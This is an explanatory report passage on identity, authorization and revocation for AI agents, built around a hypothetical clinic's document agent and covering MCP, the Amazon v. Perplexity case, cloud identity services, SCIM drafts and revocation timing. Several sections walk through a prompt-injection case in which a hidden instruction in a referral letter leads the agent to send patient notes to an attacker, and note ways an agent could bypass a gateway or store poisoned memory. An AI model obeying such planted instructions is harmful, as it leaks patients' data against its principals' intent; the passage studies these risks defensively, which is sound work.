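Zhou and Zhang describe other research systems that tie authority to single operations. AIP uses signed credentials to bind delegated authority to specific calls. With SUDP, the user approves a standard description of an operation, and a separate custodian that holds the credentials carries out only the matching operation. CAPMAS instead limits authority to a scope selected for the task, using tokens called macaroons. Any holder can add restrictions to a macaroon, but nobody can remove them. Zhou and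 Zhang also argue that tests of such systems should count the unauthorised actions an agent could still have taken, as well as those it took. A document agent with access to every patient's file might pass a hundred test runs only because nothing in the tests prompted it to open files outside its task.

### MCP checks the server first

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers the agent tools such as "read note", "list medications" and "send document". Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions instead of only reading data.

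The first version of MCP had no authentication. The protocol now uses OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of OAuth 2.0, for authorization. Ibrahim and Li note that OAuth 2.1 makes the exchange more secure but treats delegation and scope exactly as OAuth 2.0 did. The authorization server issues a token for a particular MCP server, and that server checks it.

So MCP standardises permission only at the level of the server, with what Zhou and Zhang call coarse-grained scopes. The protocol lets server operators decide whether to require a separate scope for each tool or inspect the details of each call. If Northside puts all three tools on one server and defines a single scope, an agent allowed to read a note is also allowed to send a document to anyone.

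Surapani and colleagues argue that systems should decide permission at each tool call, because only then are the agent, the action, the target and the reason all known. They treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which text from an untrusted source gets an agent to act with the user's authority. For example, an attacker who has no permission to send documents could put an instruction in a referral letter and get the document agent, which has that permission, to send them. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on someone else's behalf. At the time of the call, the system can at least check whether the doctor's task included sending anything to that recipient.

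The doctor's identity can also be lost at the MCP server, which has to log in to the clinic's records system to fetch a note. South reported in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised this second login and that developers often wrote their own solutions. If the server uses one service account for everybody, the records system will log that account for every request, even if the first token identified both the doctor and the agent.

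Another weak point was MCP's reliance on a feature that lets any program register itself with an authorization server and obtain credentials. South calls this a critical security flaw because it fills the server with anonymous clients. A token might then correctly identify its actor as client 88213, even though nobody knows who made that client.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A platform may refuse an agent even when the agent can prove that its user authorized it. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, has tested whether the user's permission is enough. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, but the company continued.

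Amazon initially won a court order against Perplexity. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The judge relied on an earlier case in which Facebook had objected to a company using its members' accounts with the members' permission. Under this reasoning, a customer's permission is enough to let an agent into their account only until the platform objects. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered the case.

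On August 4 the appeals court threw out the injunction. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the law punishes a person who does so without authorization. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that its user accesses the computers.

The court also considered how the software works. Comet runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions and never contact Amazon directly. The court held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not, by itself, amount to entering Amazon's servers.

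Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law, because customers agree to Amazon's conditions when they open an account. The August ruling concerned only a temporary order, so no court has made a final judgment on whether Perplexity may continue.

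For now, the user's permission protects the maker of a browser agent from one kind of claim in one group of states, but it doesn't oblige the platform to let the agent in. Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, that September, complaining that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that the agent can't see passwords.

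The complaint about identification puts agent developers in an awkward position, because an agent that presents its own identity, as advocates of delegation recommend, is much easier to block than one that looks like its user. Developers have a commercial reason to prefer impersonation as long as platforms can refuse agents they recognise.

The ruling is less useful for Northside's document agent, which runs on a server and contacts the insurer's systems itself. Rijo stresses that the decision covers agents running on the user's own machine, and a court might well find that the operator of a server-based agent is gaining access. The clinic would be safer with a written agreement in which the insurer accepts the agent, the form of its credentials and the scopes it may request.

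## Who hosts an agent's identity, and where are its limits enforced?

An insurer that agrees to deal with Northside's document agent also depends on the agent's host, the organisation that keeps its identity record and issues its credentials. The host determines what the record contains, who may read it and who can cut off the agent's access. Northside could keep the record in its own staff directory, or have a cloud platform, the agent's vendor or an independent registry keep it. It could also hold signed credentials in a digital wallet.

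### The clinic's own directory

Microsoft Entra ID is a directory service for staff accounts, and Entra Agent ID extends it to AI agents. Northside's administrators would control the clinic's part of the directory, called a tenant, and Microsoft would run the servers.

Microsoft explains that an Entra agent identity has no credentials of its own. Each identity comes from a template called a blueprint, which holds the certificate, key or secret and uses it to get tokens for the agent. If Northside makes ten agents from one blueprint, an administrator can apply one policy to all ten, or stop them all by disabling the blueprint. The agents still get separate tokens in their own names, but anyone who stole the blueprint's secret could act as any of them.

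The record can also include a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent. This is close to an owner of record, but the field is optional and the sponsor can be a whole group, such as the IT department.

Northside's administrators can inspect the record, but finding the agents in the logs takes some work. Microsoft states that its audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default. An agent's actions appear under the category for ordinary applications. Some agents also have a second account for systems that accept only user accounts, and actions taken through that account appear as a user's. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes a field that investigators can check to see whether an event involved an agent.

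In Entra, third-party management platforms acting under their own permissions can create only 250 agent identities per blueprint, so a hospital group using one couldn't easily give an identity to each of several thousand short-lived copies of an agent. An agent identity can get tokens only in its home tenant, so Northside's document agent can't use its Entra identity to open the insurer's systems, even if the insurer also uses Entra.

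### A cloud platform

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a similar service called AgentCore Identity. According to AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity*, it gives each agent a unique name in a central directory, whether the agent runs on AWS or on the customer's own machines. AWS's examples of the details recorded are the agent's name, its web addresses for logins, and the dates the record was created and last updated. None of these identifies an accountable person, so Northside would need to keep its own record of each agent's owner.

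AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology* describes a signed token that contains both the agent's identity and the user's, which is what delegation requires. It presents agent identities as a way to avoid impersonating users. But the list of features includes an "impersonation flow", in which an agent uses credentials that somebody has given it. Customers can therefore use a product designed for delegation to let agents impersonate users.

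Leaving AWS may be harder than joining it. Descope, which sells a competing service, points out that agents outside AWS need AWS credentials to take part and that every identity operation goes through AWS. If Northside switched platforms, it would have to re-register its agents and probably ask doctors to renew their consent, because AWS would hold the tokens that recorded it.

### The agent's vendor

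A vendor can publish an Entra blueprint that many customers add to their own tenants. Microsoft explains that each customer then has local identities for the vendor's agents and can remove them by deleting the blueprint's local entry. Keeping the agents out is more awkward, because the setting that stops staff from admitting them also stops staff from admitting ordinary applications. Administrators who don't want to block both can let the agents in but refuse them tokens.

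Customers have less control when the vendor keeps an agent's identity and logs in its own systems, as it may for agents that employees build inside a sales database. If the vendor went out of business, the agent and the evidence of what it had done could both disappear.

### Independent registries and the vLEI

Directories and platforms work best for the organisation that runs them. An insurer that has never dealt with Northside needs an outside party to confirm that the clinic exists and that a given person is allowed to speak for it.

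The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI) does this for companies. An ordinary Legal Entity Identifier is a 20-character code that tells one company from another, mostly in financial transactions. Anyone can copy the code, so presenting it doesn't prove that the presenter is that company. The vLEI puts the code in a signed credential. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the system, authorises issuers to check companies and give them these credentials. Further credentials can state that a named person holds a role at the company. The insurer follows the signatures back to GLEIF, so it doesn't need to have exchanged keys with Northside beforehand.

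The vLEI is in use, and the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for it in 2024. But its role credentials name people, and there is no standard role for an AI agent. A director with a vLEI credential could sign a statement authorising the document agent, but the insurer's software would have to interpret that statement and check whether the director had the power to make it. GLEIF is among the organisations now working on ways to verify agents, according to *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026).

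A registry also has little power over a running agent. An issuer can revoke Northside's credential, and an insurer that checks it will then refuse the agent, but the agent can keep working with any party that doesn't.

### Wallets and the European Business Wallet

A wallet is software that holds signed credentials and presents them when its owner chooses. The European Union is preparing one for organisations, called the European Business Wallet. A company would use it to prove its identity, share licences and certificates, sign documents and authorise people to act for it. Some actions, such as applying a qualified electronic signature, would have the same legal effect as their paper equivalents.

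The proposed EU wallet rules do not cover agents yet. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the version that EU governments considered in June, mentions agentic AI as a new use that later technical specifications could allow. It defines a wallet user as a natural or legal person, which excludes software, but it requires wallets to support interaction "without manual intervention". A company could probably connect an agent this way, but the wallet might then record the agent's actions as the company's own.

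Other parts of the text would suit agents well. Wallets would have to detect expired authorisations and excessive delegation in real time, and every role would have to be revocable and traceable to whoever granted it. But these authorisations are technical permissions that neither create nor limit a power of attorney. Even if a future wallet accepted Northside's agent as a user, the insurer would still need to rely on other law to determine whether the agent could bind the clinic.

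Izertis, a consultancy, says specialists haven't settled whether the EU's digital identity rules treat an agent that deals with a person's wallet as a relying party, an intermediary or a representative with a mandate. WE BUILD, a consortium working on the wallets, wants an EU strategy for agents based on both personal and business wallets, according to Biometric Update's *EU can rein in AI agents with EUDI Wallets and Business Wallets*.

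The business wallet is still a proposal. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 9 June 2026, before the European Parliament had agreed its own, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts general approach on European Business Wallet, with national flexibilities* reports. Governments hoped to finish the law by the end of the year, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European business wallets*. Under the Council's text, the Commission would then have a year to choose standards for the wallet's main functions.

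The proposal has the clearest rule on leaving a host. If a provider shuts down or loses its authorisation, the wallet's owner can transfer its identity data, credentials and transaction records to another wallet. A clinic that chose any other host would have to negotiate this right in its contract.

| Host | Who issues the credential | Who can inspect the record | Who can suspend the agent | If the host fails or the clinic leaves |
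|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's directory | The directory service, under the clinic's settings | The clinic's administrators | The clinic's administrators | The agent gets no new tokens until the clinic registers it elsewhere |
| Cloud platform | The platform | Staff with access to the clinic's cloud account | The clinic or the platform | The clinic registers its agents again and replaces stored tokens |
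| Agent's vendor | The vendor | The vendor, and the clinic as far as the vendor allows | The vendor; the clinic can block it from its own systems | The agent and its logs may disappear together |
| Independent registry | The registry or issuers it authorises | Potentially any relying party | Nobody directly; an issuer can revoke the credential | Old signatures still verify, but relying parties may be unable to check for revocation |
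| Principal's wallet | Outside issuers, with the principal adding delegations | The principal, and others as far as it shows them | The principal or an issuer, by revoking a credential | Depends on whether the principal can export its data |

An organization can combine these hosts. Northside might register the agent in its own directory, run it on AWS and use a vLEI to identify the clinic to the insurer. Northside would then have to make sure that suspending the agent in one place took effect in the others.

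### One request from login to delivery

Suppose the document agent runs on AWS and a doctor has told it to send a patient's knee notes to the insurer. While doing this, it reads a referral letter where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the notes to a different address. If the agent obeys, its request passes several points where software could stop it.

The identity provider first checks the agent when issuing a token. This check can cover who the agent is, which system it is trying to use and whether anything about it looks risky. It can't cover the attacker's address, because the agent hasn't read the letter yet. According to Microsoft, Entra's policy engine, Conditional Access, runs this check whenever Entra issues or refreshes a token.

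Conditional Access has some gaps that an administrator could easily miss. Microsoft warns that if Northside has no policy for agents, Entra allows all their token requests by default. Neither a policy for agent identities nor one for "all users" covers an agent's second, user-type account. An agent that logs in with an API key bypasses Conditional Access. Microsoft also notes that blocking is the only option for a risky login by an agent using its own identity, whereas a person can be given an extra security check.

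The agent also needs a token for the insurer's system, which it gets from a credential vault. AWS's vault encrypts stored tokens and keys, and releases each one only to the combination of agent and user that first obtained it. If the billing agent requested the document agent's token, the vault would refuse. Here, the right agent is requesting the token on behalf of the right doctor, so the vault releases it, even though it has no information about the letter.

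The agent then calls a tool named "send document" through a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. The gateway is the first point that receives the full details of the action: the tool, the file and the recipient. The doctor's identity comes from a signed token, which the language model can't change. The file and the recipient come from the model, so they could be wrong. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that a secure design should treat the model as an untrusted actor and put the check outside both the agent and its tools. AWS made such checks generally available in March (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

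The gateway passes these details to a policy decision service, which applies the clinic's rules and allows or denies the request. AWS's service denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. Northside could allow the tool to send notes only to insurers on an approved list. The attacker's address isn't on the list, so the service would deny the request even if nobody had detected the malicious instruction.

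This protection depends on correct rules, which are easy to get wrong. In an example from AWS, a retailer's policy excludes limited-edition products from bulk discounts. Someone then adds a condition limiting the exclusion to orders above 200 units. The extra condition looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. AWS's software can compare the two versions mathematically and report that the new one permits more, but it can't determine whether the retailer intended that.

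If Northside had no such list, the request would leave the clinic, and the attacker's server would accept the notes without checking anything. When the notes go to the real insurer, its application can check details that nobody at Northside can, such as whether the patient is a member and whether a matching claim exists. But it has little evidence of how the request arose, and if the gateway logs in with a shared service account, it may not be able to identify the agent that sent the request.

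The agent runs throughout in a runtime sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can open, which programs it can run and which machines it can contact. The gateway checks only the traffic that goes through it, so an agent that can run its own commands might bypass it and upload the notes directly to the attacker. A sandbox can block that connection. It is less useful for judging content, because an encrypted upload to an approved address looks much the same whether it contains the right patient's notes or the wrong one's. Nvidia sells controls of this kind with optional hardware monitoring, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026).

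### Why a check at login is not enough

The agent's identity and token were correct throughout this example, but its goal changed after the login. To catch this, Surapani and colleagues suggest tracking who passed authority to whom and where each piece of information came from. The referral system belongs in both records because the agent has permission to read it, but nobody should trust the text it supplies. A login check covers only the authority, and happens before the agent has read anything.

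More frequent checks help only if they also evaluate the agent's action. Some Microsoft services can react to certain events almost immediately instead of waiting for a token to expire, and Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* describes a second check on each request. But that check either allows or blocks the agent, so it would stop an agent that an administrator had just blocked, but probably not an approved agent sending the wrong file.

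Newer policy tools also take account of the agent's earlier actions. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that require an approval before a transfer, limit how many times an action can run, or keep a running total within a budget. The rules can also use a score that estimates whether a request contains an attack. They partly provide the limits on accumulated actions that Surapani and colleagues found missing, but they apply only within one session. An agent that opened a hundred patient records, one per session, might never reach a limit.

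Lock-in is a concern here too, because a clinic with hundreds of rules won't want to rewrite them for a new platform. AWS's main policy language, Cedar, is open source. NIST also points to AuthZEN, a specification that standardises how a gateway or application requests a decision from a separate decision service. If both products supported AuthZEN, Northside could replace one and keep the other.

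### Human approval

Northside could also have the gateway hold the request until a doctor approved it. A doctor knows things that no rule contains, and might notice at once that the address doesn't belong to an insurer. Approval is therefore an enforcement point, but it gets weaker the more the clinic uses it.

NIST compares the problem to MFA bombing, in which an attacker with a stolen password triggers repeated login prompts on the victim's phone until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks for approval too often can have the same effect without any attacker, because people learn to click "allow" to keep their work moving. This consent fatigue also makes the audit record less reliable. The log would show that the doctor approved the disclosure, even if the doctor had approved it, like two hundred others that week, without reading it.

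The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that someone could use it to collect passwords, which would again allow impersonation. The protocol's rules advise against requesting sensitive information this way.

NIST suggests approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of prompts. The doctor might approve a plan to read the knee notes, prepare one request and send it to one insurer. The agent would then ask again only if it departed from the plan. This works only if the gateway enforces the plan, because if the agent decides whether it is following the plan, the malicious letter can influence that decision too.

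Readers who replied to NIST mostly accepted the warning but doubted that better identity would be enough. One observed that an agent can switch tools, pass work to another agent or find a different route after a person has authorised it. The organisation can then lose track of whether the agent is still doing what the person wanted, even if every identity and permission is valid. The same reader thought that asking a human at every change could not solve this. Another argued that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. That overstates the problem where a gateway checks the recipient and the file, but it is a fair criticism of the broad permissions most agents have now.

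Hushmesh, a security company, argued in its reply that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including those of its administrators, key management and policy systems. If Northside tells the insurer that a doctor approved the request, the insurer has to trust all of these people and systems, and it can't tell whether the doctor read the message. Another company, Atsign, argued in its reply that people take shortcuts because they are the quickest way to get an agent working, and that the remedy is to make the safe method easier. Both companies are promoting their own designs, though NIST makes much the same point about consumers.

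AWS expects human approval to remain useful for critical operations but advises against making it the main control. For the document agent, fixed rules would handle routine requests to known insurers, and the doctor would review only requests involving a new recipient or an unusually large set of records. The approval screen should show the recipient and files exactly as the gateway received them, not a summary written by the model, because the same hidden instruction that changed the address could also change the summary.

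## What happens to an agent's identity when the agent changes or is retired?

Besides approving single requests, somebody at Northside has to approve the agent itself before it goes live. That approval covers the agent as it was that day. A year later the booking agent may have the same name but run on a newer model, follow different instructions and have more tools, and the manager who vouched for it may work somewhere else.

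### Joining, moving and leaving

Companies manage staff accounts around three events: joining, moving and leaving. When Northside hires a receptionist, the personnel department opens a file and IT creates the accounts. If the receptionist transfers to billing, the new job title prompts someone to change their access. When they resign, IT has a date by which to close everything. An agent goes through more stages, but fewer outside events mark them:

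| Stage for the agent | Nearest event for a member of staff | What prompts it for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Personnel opens a file | A developer remembers to do it, or a platform does it automatically |
| Approval | Interview, licence check, contract | The clinic's own rules, if it has any |
| Deployment | First day at work | Someone switches the agent on |
| Change | Training or a new qualification | A software release, an edited setting or a vendor's upgrade |
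| Reassignment | Transfer to another department | A team starts using the agent for something else |
| Suspension | Leave or a disciplinary inquiry | An administrator's decision |
| Retirement | Resignation, dismissal, retirement or death | Often nothing |

An agent doesn't resign, reach retirement age or renew a professional licence, and it draws no salary. A clinic would notice within a month or two if it were still paying a receptionist who had stopped coming in, but an unused agent may cost almost nothing and keep its access for years.

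Agents also change in ways that people don't. For example, a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight. Otsuka and colleagues find that agents have shorter lifecycles than people and that agents' identities are more sensitive to configuration changes.

### What SCIM automates

*SCIM Protocol Specification* (Hunt, 2015) defines SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard way for one system to create, change and look up identity records in another. When the receptionist leaves, Northside's identity provider can use SCIM to disable or delete their accounts in the scheduling, billing and email services, so nobody has to log in to all three.

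SCIM originally had records for users and groups but not for agents. *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (Abbey and Cohen, 2025) proposed adding agent records. For services that don't recognise agents, it also allowed a company to register an agent as an ordinary user, preferably with a link marking it as an agent. Without that link, anyone reviewing the accounts would take the agent for a member of staff.

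The working group set about merging their draft with a rival one, according to IETF's *SCIM Agentic Schema Draft Consolidation Progress* (2026). The resulting proposal, *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, 2026), is much shorter. Each agent's record must have a display name, a unique name and an on-off setting called `active`, and may also have a description and a list of owners. The basic record has no field for the model, prompt, tools or expiry date. The draft is an individual proposal by engineers from Microsoft, Okta and Nextident, and it expires on 7 December 2026 unless they renew it.

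Kushwaha (2026), in *SCIM Agent Governance Extension*, would add more detail to this record. The extension, also an individual draft, expands the on-off setting into five states, four of which come from an international standard on identity management:

- established: registered, but not yet able to log in
- active: in use
- suspended: switched off for now
- quarantined: frozen during a security investigation, with the record kept exactly as it was
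- archived: permanently retired.

The record would also show when the agent entered its current state and who put it there. It could include an end date, after which services should treat the agent as suspended.

The working group's March slides leave open how SCIM should handle an agent with many short-lived copies. One possibility is to keep a single record for the agent that outsiders deal with and track the copies in the company's internal systems. A separate record for every copy would require a constant stream of messages to create and delete accounts.

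None of these drafts specifies when to delete an agent, because SCIM only communicates a decision that somebody has already made. It can send a request to remove the booking agent to twelve services at once, but first someone has to notice that the clinic no longer needs the agent. At a November 2025 IETF meeting, a participant asked how often systems would update an agent's record, and the answer recorded in the notes was "implementation specific".

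An end date is the closest equivalent to a resignation in these proposals. With one, someone has to act to keep the agent instead of remembering to remove it. Kushwaha gives a search that lists agents past their end date that are still marked "active". But the date is optional, and a busy clinic might extend every agent for another year without reviewing any of them.

### Few organisations have rules for this

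Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* found that 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities. Only 14% had fully automated this work, while 27% did all of it by hand. More than 16% didn't track when new AI identities appeared. Oasis Security paid for the survey, which covered 383 IT and security professionals in August and September 2025.

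A second survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), paid for by Token Security, collected 418 responses in January 2026. Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and 82% had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year. The alliance calls the permissions that leftover agents keep "retirement debt".

The two results agree closely, although one survey asked about policies for AI identities and the other about processes for agents. Both sponsors sell identity security and helped write the questions. A small clinic with no formal policy may still remove old agents informally, but it would struggle to show an inspector that it had removed them all.

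### Which changes make a new agent?

When an agent changes, Northside can keep the agent's identity and carry on, keep the identity but approve the agent again, or retire the identity and issue a new one. Specialists haven't agreed on which to choose. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the details in an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task, but leaves the question open.

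The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with contributors from Google, Amazon and IBM, seems to give two answers in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). It recommends an identity that lasts for the agent's whole life and a separate identity for each running copy, derived from that copy's code, configuration and policy. The two are compatible if they work as layers. The booking agent would keep one name for life, and each copy's credential would show which version was running.

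Otsuka and colleagues describe a much stricter scheme that includes a hash of the model and the software version in the identity, so any change to the model makes the identity invalid. The identity then shows exactly what the clinic approved, but even a harmless update would require a new one.

The choice affects how easily someone can follow the agent's history later:

| Change | Keep the identity | Re-approve it | Issue a new one |
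|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | One history, with no sign of where the new model began | One history, divided by version | Two histories to link, and a new name for every partner to accept |
| Edited prompt | One history that hides which instructions applied | One history, if the clinic saves every version | Possibly dozens of short histories a year |
| New tool | One history, in which the old approval seems to cover the new power | One history, with a dated change in access | A clean start, which helps if the job has changed |
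| Accumulated memory | No record of what the agent had stored by a given date | One history, with dated copies of the memory | A break on paper only, if the memory moves across |
| Owner leaves | Actions lead back to someone who has gone | One history, with a dated handover | A broken history for software that hasn't changed |

**A new model version.** Northside tested the agent before approving it, but it tested the old model. The new one may be better on average but confuse left and right more often in handwritten referrals. Northside should therefore rerun the tests as part of re-approval. It can do this only if it learns about the change in time, so its contract should require the vendor to give notice and, ideally, keep the old version available for a while.

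**An edited prompt.** An edit might correct a spelling mistake or remove the instruction to check for an open referral. Either one changes the prompt's hash, so the hash can't show whether an edit matters. If a manager has to approve every edit, consent fatigue will soon set in. Northside could decide in advance which parts of the prompt need approval, such as the rules on what the agent may book or disclose, and let staff edit the rest. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends storing access policies so that an investigator can retrieve the version in force on a given date, and the clinic could store its prompts the same way.

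**A new tool.** Suppose the booking agent gains access to billing records. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent combines, and whether the user has permission to see the combined answer. A receptionist who may see appointments but not diagnoses could ask the agent an innocent question and get an answer that draws on billing codes for cancer treatment. The reviewer therefore has to consider all the agent's tools together. SCIM won't trigger this review, because Kushwaha deliberately leaves tool permissions out of the identity record and assigns them to the authorization system. A new identity makes sense if the tool gives the agent a different job, such as deciding which patients need a scan, since its record of booking scans is little evidence of how well it would do that.

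**Accumulated memory.** Some agents save notes from one task and use them in later ones. This is the hardest change to catch because there is no release date and nobody edits anything. After hundreds of bookings, the agent may have stored a useful note about a surgeon's preferences and a false instruction from a malicious letter. Its model, prompt and tools would still match what the clinic approved. Northside could review the memory on a schedule and keep dated copies in case it needed to restore one. But those copies would contain patient data, so the clinic would have to protect them and couldn't keep them indefinitely.

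**The owner of record leaves.** SCIM can make this problem worse by deleting the manager's account on their last day, which leaves the agent's record pointing to an account that no longer exists. Wahl and colleagues make owners optional and set no rule for succession. Northside would need its own rule that when an owner leaves, the clinic reviews every agent that person owned. A successor, licensed where the work requires it, would have to accept each agent explicitly, and the clinic would suspend any agent that nobody accepted. The record should keep past owners and their dates of ownership, because anyone investigating a booking made in March will need to know who was responsible for the agent at the time.

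A clinic could avoid the gap by naming a whole department as owner, but then it may be unclear who has to answer for the agent. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access* (2026) reports on a survey that asked who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Of the organisations surveyed, 28% named security or IT, 25% named development or engineering, 18% named business or product owners, and 15% weren't sure. The SCIM draft also lets one agent own another, so Northside would have to check that every chain of owners ends with a person or a unit that can answer for the agent.

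### What to keep after retirement

Retiring an agent means removing its power to act without removing the evidence of what it did. The Coalition for Secure AI's steps for removing that power include revoking the identity and its tokens, erasing the private keys, dealing with any sensitive data and withdrawing permissions that the agent passed on to others. The clinic should keep the public keys and certificates, which it needs to check old signatures.

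Northside should also keep the identity record. If the clinic deletes it, a log entry may show that agent 95cfaafb opened a patient's notes, but nobody will be able to tell what that agent was. Kushwaha recommends keeping the record in read-only form and never reactivating it. If the clinic needs the same function again, it should create a new agent. The international standard behind the five states allows an archived identity to be reactivated, but Kushwaha argues that this could quietly restore authority that somebody had withdrawn for good reason.

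A retired agent's name may also be reused. Under an expired 2015 proposal to the IETF, services would have kept deleted accounts in a hidden state, but a new account could have taken a deleted account's username. If Northside's next agent is also called "scan-booking", a log that contains only names will mix up the two agents. Logs should therefore use an identifier that the clinic never reuses.

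The Coalition for Secure AI suggests testing these records with questions an inspector might ask, such as which agents were active in a given period and what they had permission to do. To answer the first, the clinic needs every agent that it created before the period ended and had not retired before the period began, which is impossible if it has deleted the dates along with the agents. For each retired agent, Northside would need to keep:

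- its permanent identifier and every name it used
- the dates of each approval, change, suspension and retirement
- its owners, with the dates of each handover
- the versions of its model, prompt and tools
- the permissions and policies that applied at each point
- the logs of its actions, including whom it acted for.

The clinic usually can't get the old model itself, because vendors rarely hand over a copy of a version they withdraw. Northside may then be unable to rerun the wrong-knee booking to see what went wrong, and would have to rely on saved inputs and outputs. Otsuka and colleagues describe a research system, AuditableLLM, that records each update to a model in a log designed to reveal later tampering. Such a log would help an inquiry establish when the model changed, but only if whoever trains the model keeps one.

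Privacy law, however, limits how long these records can be kept, because they contain personal data. Kushwaha proposes removing the owners' personal details and keeping the rest of the record. That suits a retired agent that sorted invoices, but a medical board may need a name that a clinic has removed. A regulated clinic would do better to move the names to a restricted file and delete them only when they could no longer be needed for an inquiry. The rest of the agent's record should last at least as long as any log that mentions the agent.

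## How quickly can an agent's authority be withdrawn?

Northside can plan an agent's retirement, but it may also have to stop an agent without warning because someone has stolen its token. An administrator can order this with one click, but the imaging centre and the insurer may still accept the agent until the order reaches their systems. How long that takes depends on the method of revocation.

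### How the relying party finds out

The simplest method is to let an agent's credentials expire, which requires no revocation message. Northside issues credentials that last a few minutes and stops an agent by refusing to issue the next one. SPIFFE mostly works this way. But every agent then depends on the identity provider all day. If the credentials last five minutes and the provider is down for ten, all of Northside's agents stop.

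For longer-lasting certificates, the certificate authority can publish a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of the certificates it has withdrawn. The centre can instead check a single certificate using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). If the centre gets no answer, it has to decide whether to let the caller in. Web browsers have often allowed the connection in this case, so an attacker who can block the check can keep using a revoked certificate.

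OAuth has a standard request for cancelling a token, but it goes to the authorization server, not to the systems that accept the token. A system that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. Introspection prevents this because the system sends the token to the authorization server to check whether it is still active.

Issuers of verifiable credentials often publish a status list, a long row of bits with one for each credential. To withdraw a credential, the issuer flips its bit. The centre downloads the whole list, so the issuer can't tell whose credential the centre is checking.

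Under the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, the identity provider sends signed notices to relying parties without waiting for them to query it. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines these notices, such as one reporting that a session has ended.

| Method | What the imaging centre must do | How long the agent may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Check the expiry time against an accurate clock | Until the credential expires |
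| CRL | Download the list and look up each certificate | Until the centre downloads a new list, often hours or days |
| OCSP | Ask about the certificate and decide what to do if no answer comes | Until a saved answer runs out |
| OAuth revocation alone | Nothing | Until the token expires, if the centre checks tokens itself |
| Introspection | Ask the authorization server, ideally on every request | Until the next request, or until a saved answer runs out |
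| Status list | Download the list and look up the credential's position | Until the centre downloads a new list |
| Shared Signals and CAEP | Connect to Northside in advance, verify each notice, match it to a session and end that session | Usually seconds, if the notice arrives and the centre acts on it |

### How many actions can follow the order to stop

Suppose an agent takes r actions per second, its token has T seconds left, and the order takes d seconds to have effect at the relying party. Whichever comes first stops the agent, so the number of actions after the order is at most

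r × min(T, d).

After its authority is withdrawn, an agent that acts once every two seconds could take 1,800 more actions with a new 60-minute token, or 150 with a new 5-minute token, if no signal stops it. If a signal stops it after ten seconds, it could take 5. When the centre relies on saved answers, the delay d includes both the time the withdrawal order takes to reach the authorization server and the time until the centre checks again. If the order takes ten seconds to arrive and the centre checks sixty seconds later, the agent could take 35 more actions.

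Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, proposes limiting credentials by number of actions instead of by time. A credential good for n actions allows at most n after revocation is ordered, however fast the agent works. In a simulation, a sales agent taking 100 actions per unit of time took 6,000 unauthorised actions with a token lasting 60 units, 500 with a revocation signal that took five units to arrive, and 50 with a credential limited to 50 actions. The agent's speed was constant, so these results confirm the arithmetic but don't test a real system.

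The choice of method mattered much less for slow agents. In Parakhin's simulation of a payment agent with three levels of delegation, the average number of unauthorised actions ranged only from 15 with pushed signals to 35 with periodic checks. A limit on actions also has drawbacks. The agent has to return for a new credential each time it uses one up, and an attacker who knows the limit can use the remaining actions on whatever does the most damage.

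With several sub-agents, the bound is the sum over all of them:

r₁ × min(T₁, d₁) + r₂ × min(T₂, d₂) + …

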